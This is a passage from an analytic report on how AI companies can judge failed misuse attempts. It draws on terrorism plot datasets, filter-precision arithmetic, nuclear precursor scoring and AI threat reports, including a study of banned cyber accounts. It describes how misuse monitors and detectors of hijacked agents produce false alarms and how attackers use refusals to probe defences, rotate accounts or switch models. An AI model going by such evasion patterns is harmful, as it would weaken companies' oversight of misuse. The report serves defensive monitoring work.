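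Data on more ordinary extremist crime have the same weakness. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) describes PIRUS-Plots, a START dataset of 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes in the United States from 1990 to 2021. The dataset includes only premeditated crimes for which someone took at least one practical step, such as watching a target or trying to get a weapon. Excluding 232 financial crimes leaves 1,201 plots. The plotters used a weapon in 42.8% of them and achieved their immediate aim in about 30%. The authorities foiled roughly half, and just over 8% failed through error or a faulty weapon.

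The share of foiled plots in PIRUS-Plots rose from 40.7% in 1990–2000 to 55.7% in 2011–2021. There are reasons to suspect that both a growing threat and better policing contributed. Plotters moved away from property crimes, which usually succeed, towards mass-casualty plots, which usually fail. The FBI expanded its joint terrorism task forces from 35 before the 2001 attacks to more than 200. Informants featured in about a quarter of cases in the 1990s and nearly 40% in the last decade.

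Mass-casualty plots grew from about a third of all the crimes to more than half. This worrying change is visible in what people were planning to do, but counting the failed plots would not have revealed it.

### Learning from how a plot failed

Binder's point about capability supports a different prediction, that other people could succeed with the same method. If several unrelated groups get stuck at the same step, that step is probably a real barrier, and anything that removes it deserves attention. A successful attack shows only that one group got past every barrier.

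A botched attempt usually reveals more about capability than a foiled plot, because it tests the weapon. Police usually foil a plot before anyone finds out whether the weapon would have worked, so the evidence of capability may amount to some purchases and a suspect's boasts. START also knows little about the plotters. Its separate database of 541 individual actors doesn't record the education of 393 of them, so it is only of limited help in judging how much expertise a plot requires.

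Binder found 12 individuals whose CBRN attacks each killed at least five people, 203 in total. All had criminal motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education. These cases are strong evidence that lack of training does not always protect the public, though someone who studied only the failures of ideological groups could conclude that it does.

PIRUS-Plots offers a rough guide to which plots deserve most concern. Jensen and colleagues report that plots were close to ten times more likely to succeed when someone acquired a weapon, and much less likely to succeed when they required weapons that are hard to get. People who expressed threats beforehand also succeeded less often, presumably because others heard them. So a would-be attacker who already has a suitable weapon and says nothing is more dangerous than one who talks openly about a weapon he cannot make.

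### Whether the same people try again

The remaining prediction is that someone who failed will later succeed. START's best evidence on this is 32 CBRN plots that the actors are known to have abandoned. In 12 of them (37.5%), the same people later plotted a conventional attack. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by Islamic State dropped a plan for a chemical attack and tried to get a bomb onto an airliner. When that failed, it went back to a chemical plan, which the authorities stopped. In Britain in 2016, a couple planned to use ricin, then turned to a home-made bomb.

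Like Aum, these people changed weapons without giving up violence. Binder suggests that if a CBRN plot is unlikely to work, a government that forces the plotters to abandon it could push them towards a bomb that does. He raises this only as a possibility, since a government would also have to consider the risk of losing track of the plot.

But 37.5% is a poor estimate of how often people who give up try again. It is inflated because a person who quietly drops a plan usually leaves no evidence, and investigators may learn of the plan only after arresting him for the next one. It is also lowered by missed connections between plots. Binder thinks that some people who carried out conventional attacks may have considered CBRN weapons first without anyone finding out, although he has no evidence that many did. The 12 cases are further plots, whether or not they succeeded.

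In PIRUS-Plots, 67.6% of the more than 1,550 perpetrators appear only once, but this is weak evidence that people give up after a failed plot. Everyone in the dataset had been arrested, charged or convicted, and people in prison have little chance to try again. The other 505 did not necessarily fail and try again, because their multiple entries can include successes or separate attacks in one campaign. The dataset links each person to each plot and its outcome, so a researcher could put the plots in order and see what followed a failure, but would still need to correct for time in custody.

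The researchers also compared plotters with people who made vague threats but took no practical step. This comparison is closer to an AI company's situation, since many of the users it flags have only talked. People who had radicalised in a small clique were 5.5 times as likely to move on to violent crime as to stop at threats. But everyone in the comparison group was already in a database of extremists, usually because of an arrest, an indictment or membership of a known group. The comparison therefore leaves out people who said something alarming once and were never heard of again, and there may be a great many of them.

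### Plots that stay secret

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) lists 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets from 1987 to October 2010, drawn from press reports, government statements and court records. The authorities or other outside forces stopped 128 of them. Another 15 failed during the attempt, and the plotters called off nine. Public sources conflicted or gave too little information to establish why the remaining 24 failed.

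Dahl wanted to know which kinds of intelligence help stop plots. Of the 89 thwarted plots in the United States, 66 were foiled at least partly through informants, undercover agents or tips from the public. Intercepted communications featured in only 11. He concludes that ordinary police work matters more than clever analysis of scattered clues. But he admits that his list is seriously limited because it contains only failed plots, so it cannot show whether informants and tips were just as common in plots that succeeded.

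Secrecy also distorts these numbers. Agencies have good reasons to hide how they learned of a plot, especially when they intercepted somebody's messages. According to START, Binder suspects that many plots recorded as the result of "probable cause" searches, which police carry out when they have good grounds to suspect a crime, began with a surveillance tip-off. *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry*, an exploratory study that used POICN to compare how the authorities stopped plots around the world, found that interdictions often came from probable cause searches, surveillance operations and unknown causes. If Binder is right, some of the interdictions it attributes to searches should be attributed to surveillance.

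The records differ on how often plots were discovered by chance. Binder was struck by how many CBRN plots came to light through chance encounters with the police, and how few through informants. Dahl found a chance encounter in only nine of his 128 thwarted plots. Part of the gap may be real, because Dahl's list is limited to American targets and includes every kind of weapon. But nobody outside the agencies can tell how much of the gap comes from what they chose to disclose.

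Publicity can also inflate the record of foiled plots. Officials like to announce them, and terrorists like to claim them. Khalid Shaikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, told a US military tribunal that he had played a part in at least 30 plots and plans. One of Dahl's three case studies of foiled plots is the Lackawanna Six, a group of men from near Buffalo, New York, who had trained at an al-Qaeda camp. They were not actively planning any attack when the FBI arrested them in 2002.

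Late disclosure also makes recent years look quieter than they were. START's researchers went back as far as January 2000 to add cases that had emerged since their earlier searches or that they had missed. The anthrax bacteria in Kameido took more than six years to identify. The last year with more than ten CBRN events in START's database was 2017. The decline since then is probably real, but some events may not have surfaced yet. A single announcement can have the opposite effect. In 1998 the Chinese government created a spike in the worldwide total by reporting 22 events by one group. It reported only two other events in 35 years.

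### One failure under several labels

Researchers can classify the same plot differently even when the facts are public. On Christmas Day 2009, a man tried to blow up an airliner, and his device went off without killing anyone. The US National Counterterrorism Center recorded this as an attack, while Dahl recorded it as a failed attack. The table shows how three sets of rules classify some typical outcomes.

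| What happened | START's CBRN database | Dahl's list | PIRUS-Plots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weapon works but harms nobody | Attack | Failed in execution | Successful on the looser measure |
| The weapon fails when the attacker tries to use it | Attack | Failed in execution | Failed |
| The police stop the plot beforehand | Non-attack | Thwarted | Foiled |
| The plotter gives up | Non-attack | Called off | Failed under one definition, no clear place under another |

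The last entry for PIRUS-Plots reflects an inconsistency in its documentation. Jensen and colleagues first define failed attacks to include plots that the plotter abandoned, but later limit them to attempts to use a weapon that went wrong. Their three outcomes (failed, foiled and weapon used) add up to 100%, so abandoned attempts have no category of their own. The choice of success measure matters even more, because plotters used a weapon in 27.9% of mass-casualty plots, but only 9.1% of these plots caused the four or more casualties that count as achieving the goal.

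Later users of the data can blur the categories again. *Modeling Terrorist Attack Cycles as a Stochastic Process* (Clark and Guarrieri, 2021) uses POICN to simulate a plotter moving through the stages of an attack, from planning to using a weapon. At each stage, probabilities from the data determine whether the plotter continues, gives up or gets caught. One aim was to find the stage at which plotters are most likely to abort.

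POICN had a separate code for plotters who failed to produce a working weapon. Clark and Guarrieri recoded those cases as abandonment because they reasoned that people who cannot make the weapon have to give up the plot. This is reasonable for their purpose, since the plot ends either way. But it groups plotters who failed and still want to kill with those who lost interest. A high abandonment rate in such a model could therefore mean that plotters often change their minds, or that the work was too difficult for them at the time.

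The simulation also assumes that a plotter pursues only one CBRN agent at a time, so it cannot represent a group that keeps working on one weapon while another is failing, as Aum did when it developed sarin. In 51 of the 593 events in START's current database, the actors explored both chemical and biological agents.

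## Estimating how much one failed attempt raises the risk

Records of past plots do not give a reliable figure for how often people who fail go on to succeed. An AI company has to estimate how likely a flagged user is to really intend an attack, and how likely a real attacker is to succeed after a first failure. Arithmetic can still show which guesses change the answer most. The numbers in the examples are invented unless they come from a named work.

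### How many flagged users are real attackers

Suppose an AI company has 1 billion users, and 100 of them are future attackers, people set on an attack whether or not they would succeed. The company's filter flags half of them, along with one in every 100,000 innocent users. That produces 50 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The filter's precision, the share of flagged users who are future attackers, is about 0.5%.

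The flag is still strong evidence. About one in 200 flagged users will become an attacker, compared with one in 10 million users overall, so a flagged user is about 50,000 times as likely as the average user to become one. But about 199 of every 200 flagged users will not become attackers. People who hear only one of these figures may want to call the police or switch the filter off, depending on which one they hear.

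*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, gives the general formula. In slightly different notation, it is:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of real attackers that the filter catches, and f is the share of innocent users that it flags. When attackers are this rare, f affects precision far more than s does. A filter that caught all 100 attackers would still have only about 1% precision, while one that caught half of them but made a tenth as many false alarms would reach nearly 5%.

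Human reviewers can then rule out most of the innocent users the filter flagged. Suppose they look for evidence that is 100 times as likely to turn up for a real attacker as for an innocent user, such as a message naming a victim and a date. Before the review, the odds that a flagged user was a real attacker were 50 to 10,000, or 1 to 200. Multiplying by 100 gives 1 to 2, so about one in three users with such evidence is a real attacker. Reviewers would get this result if they escalated 40 of the 50 real attackers (80%) and 80 of the 10,000 innocent users (0.8%). They would also dismiss the other 10 real attackers, in addition to the 50 that the filter missed.

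The multiplication is valid only if the review adds evidence that the filter did not already use. If the filter flagged a question about poison and the reviewer is alarmed by the same question, the company has counted one piece of evidence twice.

The base rate is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody knows how many future attackers use chatbots. The table shows the same filter and review with different guesses for the base rate.

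| Future attackers among 1 billion users | True alarms | False alarms | Precision of the filter | Chance of a real attacker after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 100 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 5% | 83% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates. In one of its examples, 1% of interactions are attacks, and a defence stops 900 of 1,000 attacks but also interrupts 990 harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6%, the share of interrupted interactions that are attacks. If attacks were ten times rarer, the same defence would have a precision of about 8%. To restore its original precision, it would have to interrupt harmless interactions about a tenth as often.

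Tests of real detectors show the same drop. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. One detector ranked an attack above a harmless case about 88% of the time, but when 2% of cases were attacks, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts were true.

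That detector's precision also depended on which harmless cases the researchers used, falling from 11.7% with ordinary ones to 3.9% with harder ones. An AI company will have the same trouble with crime novelists, toxicology students and security researchers, who have good reason to ask alarming questions. A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 across all users can hide a much higher rate among people like these. Scores on public benchmarks will not reveal this, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks also contain far more misuse than real traffic does.

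Whether a precision of 0.5% is acceptable depends on what the company does with the flags. In fraud detection, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out, a bank might tolerate many false alarms if each one leads only to a call back before a large transfer. Similarly, an AI company could reasonably have staff read 10,050 flagged conversations to find 50 attackers, but it could hardly justify reporting all 10,050 users to the police.

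### What happens after a first failure

Suppose a real attacker has just failed once. Each try succeeds with probability p, and after every failure the attacker tries again with probability r. Let S be the probability that the attacker later succeeds.

To succeed later, the attacker must first try again, which happens with probability r. That try either succeeds, with probability p, or fails, with probability 1 − p. A second failure puts the attacker back in the same position as after the first, with the same chance S of later success. So:

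S = r × (p + (1 − p) × S)

Moving the terms with S to one side gives S × (1 − (1 − p)r) = rp, and therefore:

S = rp / (1 − (1 − p)r)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p = 0.05), an attacker who has just failed has about a 5% chance of succeeding later when the chance of trying again after each failure is 50% (r = 0.5), and a 31% chance when it is 90% (r = 0.9). The chance is higher in the second case because the attacker makes about six more tries on average, rather than about one.

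A failed attempt that teaches the attacker nothing slightly lowers the chance that they will eventually succeed. For the more persistent attacker, that chance falls from 34% before the first attempt to 31% after it fails, because one fewer attempt remains. A failed attempt raises a company's estimate of the risk mainly because it reveals someone the company did not know about. If the company already knew everything about the attacker, such a failure would lower its estimate.

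If a reviewed user has a one in three chance of being a real attacker, and a real attacker who fails has a 31% chance of succeeding later, the combined risk from that user is about 10%. With the lower persistence estimate, it is about 1.6%. For a flagged user whom nobody has reviewed, the risk is roughly 0.02% to 0.15%.

Persistence strongly affects these results, but a company can only partly observe it. Someone who switches to another company's model, works without AI, or chooses a different weapon is still trying again, so r has to include those attempts. A ban may therefore reduce the attempts the company sees without reducing r much. A measure that did lower r from 0.9 to 0.5 would cut the chance of later success from 31% to 5%. Halving p instead would cut it only to 18%.

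Attackers differ in persistence, and each return after a failure is evidence that an attacker is persistent. Suppose that nine in ten attackers have a 0.5 chance of returning after each failure (r), and the rest have an r of 0.9. Among those who return once, one in six is from the persistent group. Among those who return five times, about two in three are. This calculation holds only if each return is a separate attempt. Someone who rewords a refused question five times in ten minutes has shown much less persistence than someone who comes back in five different months.

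### Learning between tries

So far p has been constant, but attackers may learn from failure. Suppose the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points after each failure, to 10% on the second try and 15% on the third. Compared with a constant p of 5%, this raises the chance of later success from 5% to 12% for the less persistent attacker and from 31% to 64% for the more persistent one. The increase in percentage points is larger for the more persistent attacker, who is more likely to reach the later attempts, when the chance of success is higher.

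*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) looked for this kind of learning in records of 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist organisations between 1970 and 2017. An attack counted as a success if it killed at least one person. Within a run of failures, later attacks wounded more people than the first, so the groups were not just repeating attacks until one succeeded by luck. But the runs were longer than they would have been if the groups had learned steadily.

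To explain this, the researchers modelled an attempt as separate parts. A group either reuses its best recent version of each part or makes a new one. Groups that look back at too few past attempts lose their good versions and stop improving, while groups that look back slightly further keep getting better. Two groups that start out alike can therefore have very different results.

The data partly support this. The number of organisations that failed and then had no success for at least five years was of the same order as the number that eventually succeeded. Both had runs of failures of similar length, so counting failures would not have distinguished them. But the gaps between attempts shortened only for organisations that later succeeded, and only those organisations improved significantly between their first and second attacks.

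An AI company could look for the same signs in a user who keeps returning, but the evidence for using them to forecast what one user will do is weak. The early difference in timing between the terrorist groups only just reached statistical significance. Yin and colleagues used only research grant applications to test whether timing could predict eventual success. In the terrorism data, a failure was an attack that took place but killed nobody, which is very different from a refused request to a chatbot.

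The learning model, which assumes that the chance of success rises with each attempt, does not fit every failure. It suits Aum's chemical programme, but the cult learned little from the failures of its biological programme, so a constant chance of success fits that case better. The chance can also fall between attempts if a company closes a gap in its safeguards or an attacker runs out of money.

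### Scoring an event by how close it came

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more developed way of judging a single near miss. In 1978 a review committee recommended that the NRC make more use of operating experience, and an inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident reached a similar conclusion. The NRC responded by setting up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates the chance that an event at a nuclear power plant would have led to reactor core damage.

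NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the steps. Plant operators report faults and shutdowns, and a national laboratory uses a list of criteria to screen out about 85% of the reports. An analyst then adjusts a computer model of the particular plant to match what was broken or switched off, and calculates the chance of core damage. The calculation allows for repairs or other actions the crew could have taken.

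If the event was a shutdown or a loss of power, its score is the chance of core damage given that event. If equipment was out of order but nothing else went wrong, the score is the extra chance of core damage while the fault lasted. An event is generally a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant was found to have cracked nozzles, a damaged reactor vessel head and possible faults in its emergency cooling, which together scored six in a thousand.

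An event's score does not always match how alarming it looks. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant caught fire and the reactor shut down automatically. The event scored six in a million, below the plant's threshold of 18 in a million for shutdowns, so it did not count as a precursor.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows why scoring each event's risk is better than counting events. Operators filed 165 reports in 2024, and the NRC identified ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection rather than a report. Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, both involving a loss of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk but less than 3% of the count.

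An AI company could score failed attempts in a similar way, by asking what else the attacker still needed. Suppose a chatbot refuses to help a would-be poisoner. He has a 50% chance of finding instructions elsewhere, a 20% chance of getting the ingredients, a 10% chance of making the poison correctly and a 50% chance of delivering it. Multiplying these gives him a one in 200 chance of succeeding. Now suppose somebody leaves a bomb in a crowded station, and it fails because of a part that works 30% of the time. Both cases count as one failed attempt, but the bomb was 60 times more likely to cause harm.

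Such a score would be much rougher than the NRC's, because the NRC has a detailed model of every plant, while an AI company would be guessing at most of the steps. The steps are also linked. Someone who can make a poison is probably better than average at getting the ingredients, so multiplying the probabilities of each step as if they were independent can understate the danger. Even a rough score has some value, because people tend to find a near miss reassuring when nobody has estimated how close it came to causing harm.

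The NRC also looks for overlapping faults, such as a backup generator that could not have started during a week when the other one was in maintenance. An AI company could similarly check whether its other safeguards were working when an attempt failed. If a refusal stopped the user while the filter behind it was switched off, the attempt came closer to succeeding than it seemed.

### Heinrich's triangle

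Workplace safety has a simpler rule for forecasting large events from small ones. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, a pioneer of accident prevention, estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the serious ones in proportion.

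In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) found little support for Heinrich's ratio. Nobody has been able to locate the original data, and Heinrich kept changing his description of the 330 accidents without explaining why. In the first edition of his book, they all had the same cause. In the second they were of the same kind, and in the third they also involved the same person. The third description implausibly implies that a builder who falls from the tenth floor has a ten in eleven chance of being unhurt.

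Managers have also often misread the top of the triangle, taking Heinrich's "major injury" to mean a death. He counted any case reported to an insurer or to the state compensation authority, and many of these were far from serious. Serious injuries also don't always decline at the same rate as minor ones. Between 1999 and 2003, insurance claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000.

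Two larger studies disagree about whether small events predict deaths. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Each extra event without an injury raised the odds of a fatal accident at the same mine the next year by 8%, or by 2% after they adjusted for hours worked and other injuries. With the same adjustments, each permanently disabling injury raised the odds by 37%, but two categories of severity in between had no clear effect. Whether the data fit Heinrich's triangle depended on how they divided injuries by severity.

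Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, studied construction companies' records covering more than 3 trillion hours of work. They found no discernible link between deaths at a company and its rate of recordable injuries, which can be as minor as a cut that needs four stitches. *Safety in the Boardroom*, a guide for company leaders, likewise reports that injury rates fell across industries while the death rate stayed about the same for more than a decade.

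Differences in the kind of small event probably explain part of the disagreement. In the mining data, an event without an injury could be an unplanned explosion, a roof fall or a worker trapped for half an hour, any of which could easily have killed someone. A cut finger, by contrast, is weak evidence of whether a scaffold will collapse. Manuele makes a similar exception, accepting that frequent accidents may point to more severe ones when they involve high-energy sources, such as moving vehicles or electricity.

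AI companies have even less reason to expect a fixed ratio, because the number of refusals also depends on how often each person tries and how sensitive the filter is. The blocked attempts most worth studying share a method with a serious attack and got a long way towards one.

### Opponents who adapt

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that engineering methods are misleading when the danger comes from people, because people, unlike reactors and scaffolds, can change their behaviour when someone assesses them. They were criticising a formula that calculates terrorism risk by multiplying the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. The NRC's programme does not face this problem directly, because it excludes security-related reports.

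An attacker who knows the defender's estimates can make them wrong. If the defender ranks five possible attacks and prepares for the most likely one, the attacker can choose one from the middle of the list. The ranking can also become self-fulfilling if an uncertain attacker picks the method the defender thinks is most likely to work. An AI company that publishes detailed risk scores for particular methods could cause either problem.

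The estimate also depends on the attacker's patience. One attacker may strike as soon as success looks possible, while another waits until it looks nearly certain. The patient attacker makes fewer attempts, but each is more likely to succeed. The p in the persistence formula is therefore partly the attacker's choice. A long gap after a failed attempt may mean that the attacker is preparing better or has lost interest.

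Brown and Cox give an example in which a defender does better by splitting a budget between two possible attacks, even though one is twice as likely to succeed. Each attack could kill a million people. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it won't and the attacker turns to A. Protecting only against B would then save 540,000 lives on average, while spreading the same budget over both would save 576,000.

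Refusals can serve as this kind of research. With only an account, an attacker learns which requests a company blocks and can switch to another method or model. A precursor score based only on the original request would not reflect this. If the company responds to a blocked attempt by strengthening only the filter that caught it, it may be making B safer just as the attacker moves to A.

But better information can also discourage an attacker. If the attacker in the example could check both methods in advance, they would have a 28% chance of finding that neither works and giving up. A refusal that convinces people they will fail everywhere could lower the risk, although this is hard to achieve while some models lack safeguards.

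In a reply to a critic, Brown and Cox add that expert estimates of what attackers will do may be worse than useless when the attackers know things the experts do not. They recommend using a range of probabilities and choosing the action with the least bad worst case. Scores based on remaining barriers are still useful for this, because testers can check whether a model gives dangerous help, or whether a filter stops it, without predicting anyone's intentions.

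A range is often enough to make a decision. For the reviewed user in the earlier example, the risk of a successful attack was between 1.6% and 10%, depending on persistence. Either figure would justify keeping the records and having an investigator look further, so a more exact value of r would be of little use to the company at that stage. The company would need a better estimate before taking a step that it considers justified at 10% but not at 1.6%, such as giving the user's name to the police.

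## Recording blocked attempts and reading the trend

An AI company can use its records of failed misuse attempts to recognise a user who comes back, or to see whether misuse overall is getting worse. It has to record the details it needs when the attempt happens, because it may delete the conversation within weeks.

### What to write down

The table lists what a useful record would contain, with entries from an invented case.

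| Field | Example entry | What it helps to decide later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the user sought | Access to a hospital's network, to demand a ransom | Whether a later request has the same aim |
| What stopped it | Two refusals, then an automatic filter | Which safeguards to test |
| How far the user had got | Already held a stolen staff password | How close the attempt came to harm |
| What the user lacked | Skill to get beyond the first machine | Whether a better model would fill the gap |
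| Which model was used | Name, version and date | Whether newer models refuse the same request |
| Links to earlier accounts | Same payment card as an account banned in March | Whether one person is persisting |
| What happened afterwards | No known attack after six months | Whether such records predict anything |

The first field should give the aim separately from the method, since Aum and many later plotters changed weapons without changing their aim.

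Public databases often lack these details. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near-harm involving AI, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues found in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that nearly every entry has a date, a description, the system involved and the people harmed or nearly harmed. Fields for the attacker's intent and how the system failed are optional, and contributors fill them in inconsistently. A company that wants to compare cases should require such fields and accept "unknown" as an answer.

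One record should cover everything an actor tried, because a model often helps with some requests in a campaign and refuses others. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reports that in 2023 a Chinese hacking group got a model to translate technical papers and find coding errors, but the model refused to write code that looked malicious. A tally of refusals would count this group as blocked, although it got much of what it wanted.

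Accounts also don't correspond reliably to people. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically and rotate through them. Others use someone else's account. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The activity would have appeared under those customers' names.

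The last field is the hardest to fill in, but attackers sometimes reveal the outcome when they use a chatbot for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help. If OpenAI had stopped recording the case after the refusal, it would have counted it as a success.

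OpenAI found similar paperwork in other influence operations, including one described in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). But people who write to their superiors have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI also warns that it cannot verify what scammers' messages suggest about their earnings. A record of the outcome should therefore include the source of the information.

### What a count needs

Suppose a company blocks 200 serious attempts in the first half of a year and 300 in the second. If its users grew from 400 million to 600 million, the rate of blocked attempts stayed at one per 2 million users. If the number of users did not change but a new filter caught 60% of attempts where the old one caught 40%, there were 500 attempts in each half. Someone who knows only the two totals would see a 50% rise in both cases.

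A count therefore needs a denominator suited to the kind of misuse. For computer intrusion, the number of people using coding tools is probably better than the total number of users. The denominator should also leave out conversations that the company cannot inspect.

Misuse counts for a model should be compared with how much that model is used. Anthropic reports that only one of its published misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and that case was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. The company points to the extra safeguards on Mythos against harmful cyber work. These may well be the reason, but a model with fewer users would also have fewer cases.

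Companies deliberately keep changing how they detect misuse. OpenAI writes in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that every operation it disrupts helps it refine its defences. A company should log each new filter, each change in a filter's sensitivity, any increase in investigators and any new source of outside tips. It could also leave an old filter running unchanged on a sample of conversations and count only what that filter catches. Another check is to send the same test requests through the system every month and measure how many it flags, although real attackers will change their wording.

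### A study of 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for a trend in Anthropic's records of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automatic safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts, and the researchers selected those with enough detail to classify. The sample therefore omits some cyber bans and is not random.

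The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 methods. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers the user's intent and skill, any other intelligence about them, and their efforts to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how much the model could help with the harm, and how risky the interface was. Tools that can automate actions get the most points.
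- Impact (up to 30 points) covers the actual or potential consequences.

Claude graded the users' technical skill from their prompts and their use of tools. Filters and investigators supplied the ratings for impact.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in one part makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead. A user who builds working malicious software but has no known victim could get full marks for threat and vulnerability but zero for impact. That user would score 70 under addition and zero under multiplication. The researchers chose addition to catch such cases early, and they acknowledge that the score therefore does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The NRC's score for reactor faults, by contrast, is an estimated probability of damage.

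The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Over the whole year, the most common use of AI was writing malicious software, which 560 accounts (67%) did. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used AI to move between machines inside a victim's network, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues found no other method that distinguished high-risk accounts so well. This finding is partly circular, because the researchers also say their scoring gives such activities the highest risk weight.

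### Skill and breadth as poor guides

The risk score was only weakly related to hackers' technical skill and the number of methods they used, the two things investigators have traditionally judged them by. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it could account for about 8% of the variation. The number of methods had a correlation of 0.27 with the score and could account for about 7%.

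Guru and colleagues think this is because AI now supplies the skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users tried nearly as many methods as the most skilled, an average of about 16 compared with about 20.

The way Anthropic chose the accounts may also have made skill and danger look less closely correlated in the sample than they are among all would-be attackers. An unskilled user probably enters the sample only if something else about the case is alarming, whereas a skilled one may attract an investigation through skill alone. Errors in Claude's grading would weaken the correlation further.

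The correlations are a reason to record blocked attempts even when the user seems clumsy. They do not show that skill is irrelevant to who causes damage, because the study compared skill with a score, not with the results of attacks.

### What else could produce the rise

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise in medium-or-higher risk. The timing makes this a serious possibility. In mid-September 2025, about halfway through the study, Anthropic discovered a major espionage campaign run largely by AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company then expanded its detection and improved its filters for cyber misuse. Those changes probably affected which accounts the company found in the following months.

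Selection could produce the same rise without any increase in dangerous users. Suppose each half-year's sample contained 100 accounts of medium or higher risk. If the number of low-risk accounts in the sample fell from 198 to 78, the share at medium or higher risk would rise from about 34% to about 56%. This could happen if investigators spent more time on serious cases, or if automatic bans removed simple cases before anyone had written enough detail to classify them.

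Better models could also raise the scores. The vulnerability part depends on what the model can do, so the same request from the same person may score higher after an upgrade. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an average increase of only about 6 points would lift the share above the medium-risk line from 33.5% to 56.1%. Users with a better model can do more damage, so the rise would reflect a real change in risk, but it would not mean that more malicious people had started using the model.

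Users' requests changed much less than their scores. The most common methods stayed largely the same, and the median user tried 16 methods in each half. Activity shifted somewhat towards work inside networks that attackers had already entered. Searches for user accounts on those networks rose by 8.9%, while the use of AI for phishing, which tricks people into giving access, fell by 8.6%. These changes fit the researchers' view that attackers are using AI at later stages of an attack, but they look small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier accounts.

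Guru and colleagues could reply that their catalogue misses the most important change. ATT&CK has entries for individual methods but none for an AI system that links the steps of an attack and decides what to do next. The espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 with 30 methods, while several low-risk users tried more than 30. A good record therefore also needs a field for how much of the work the AI did without human direction.

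Anthropic could narrow down the cause by publishing the three parts of the score separately for each half-year, and by rescoring the later cases as if the users had used the earlier models. Next year's figures will be harder to compare because the company has already used the study to adjust its filters towards the highest-risk users. Their share of bans may rise even if attackers do nothing new.

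The study also stops when the company bans the account, so it cannot show whether the score predicts later harm. Police cases, victims' reports and other companies' records might reveal what high-scoring and low-scoring users did next. The espionage campaign's maximum score doesn't show that the score is predictive, because impact counts towards the score and Anthropic already knew about the successful intrusions.

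### Threat reports from 2024 to 2026

Companies' public threat reports go back further than the study, and the early ones described modest gains for attackers. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts linked to five state-affiliated hacking groups from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly used AI to find public information, translate, fix code and draft deceptive emails. Microsoft wrote that neither company had yet seen particularly novel attacks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that its models offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for such work, which was consistent with earlier tests of GPT-4 involving outside experts.

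Both companies nevertheless treated the activity as a possible warning. Microsoft published its findings partly to expose early moves by known attackers. OpenAI argued that the most sophisticated groups' use of AI signals practices that may later become widespread.

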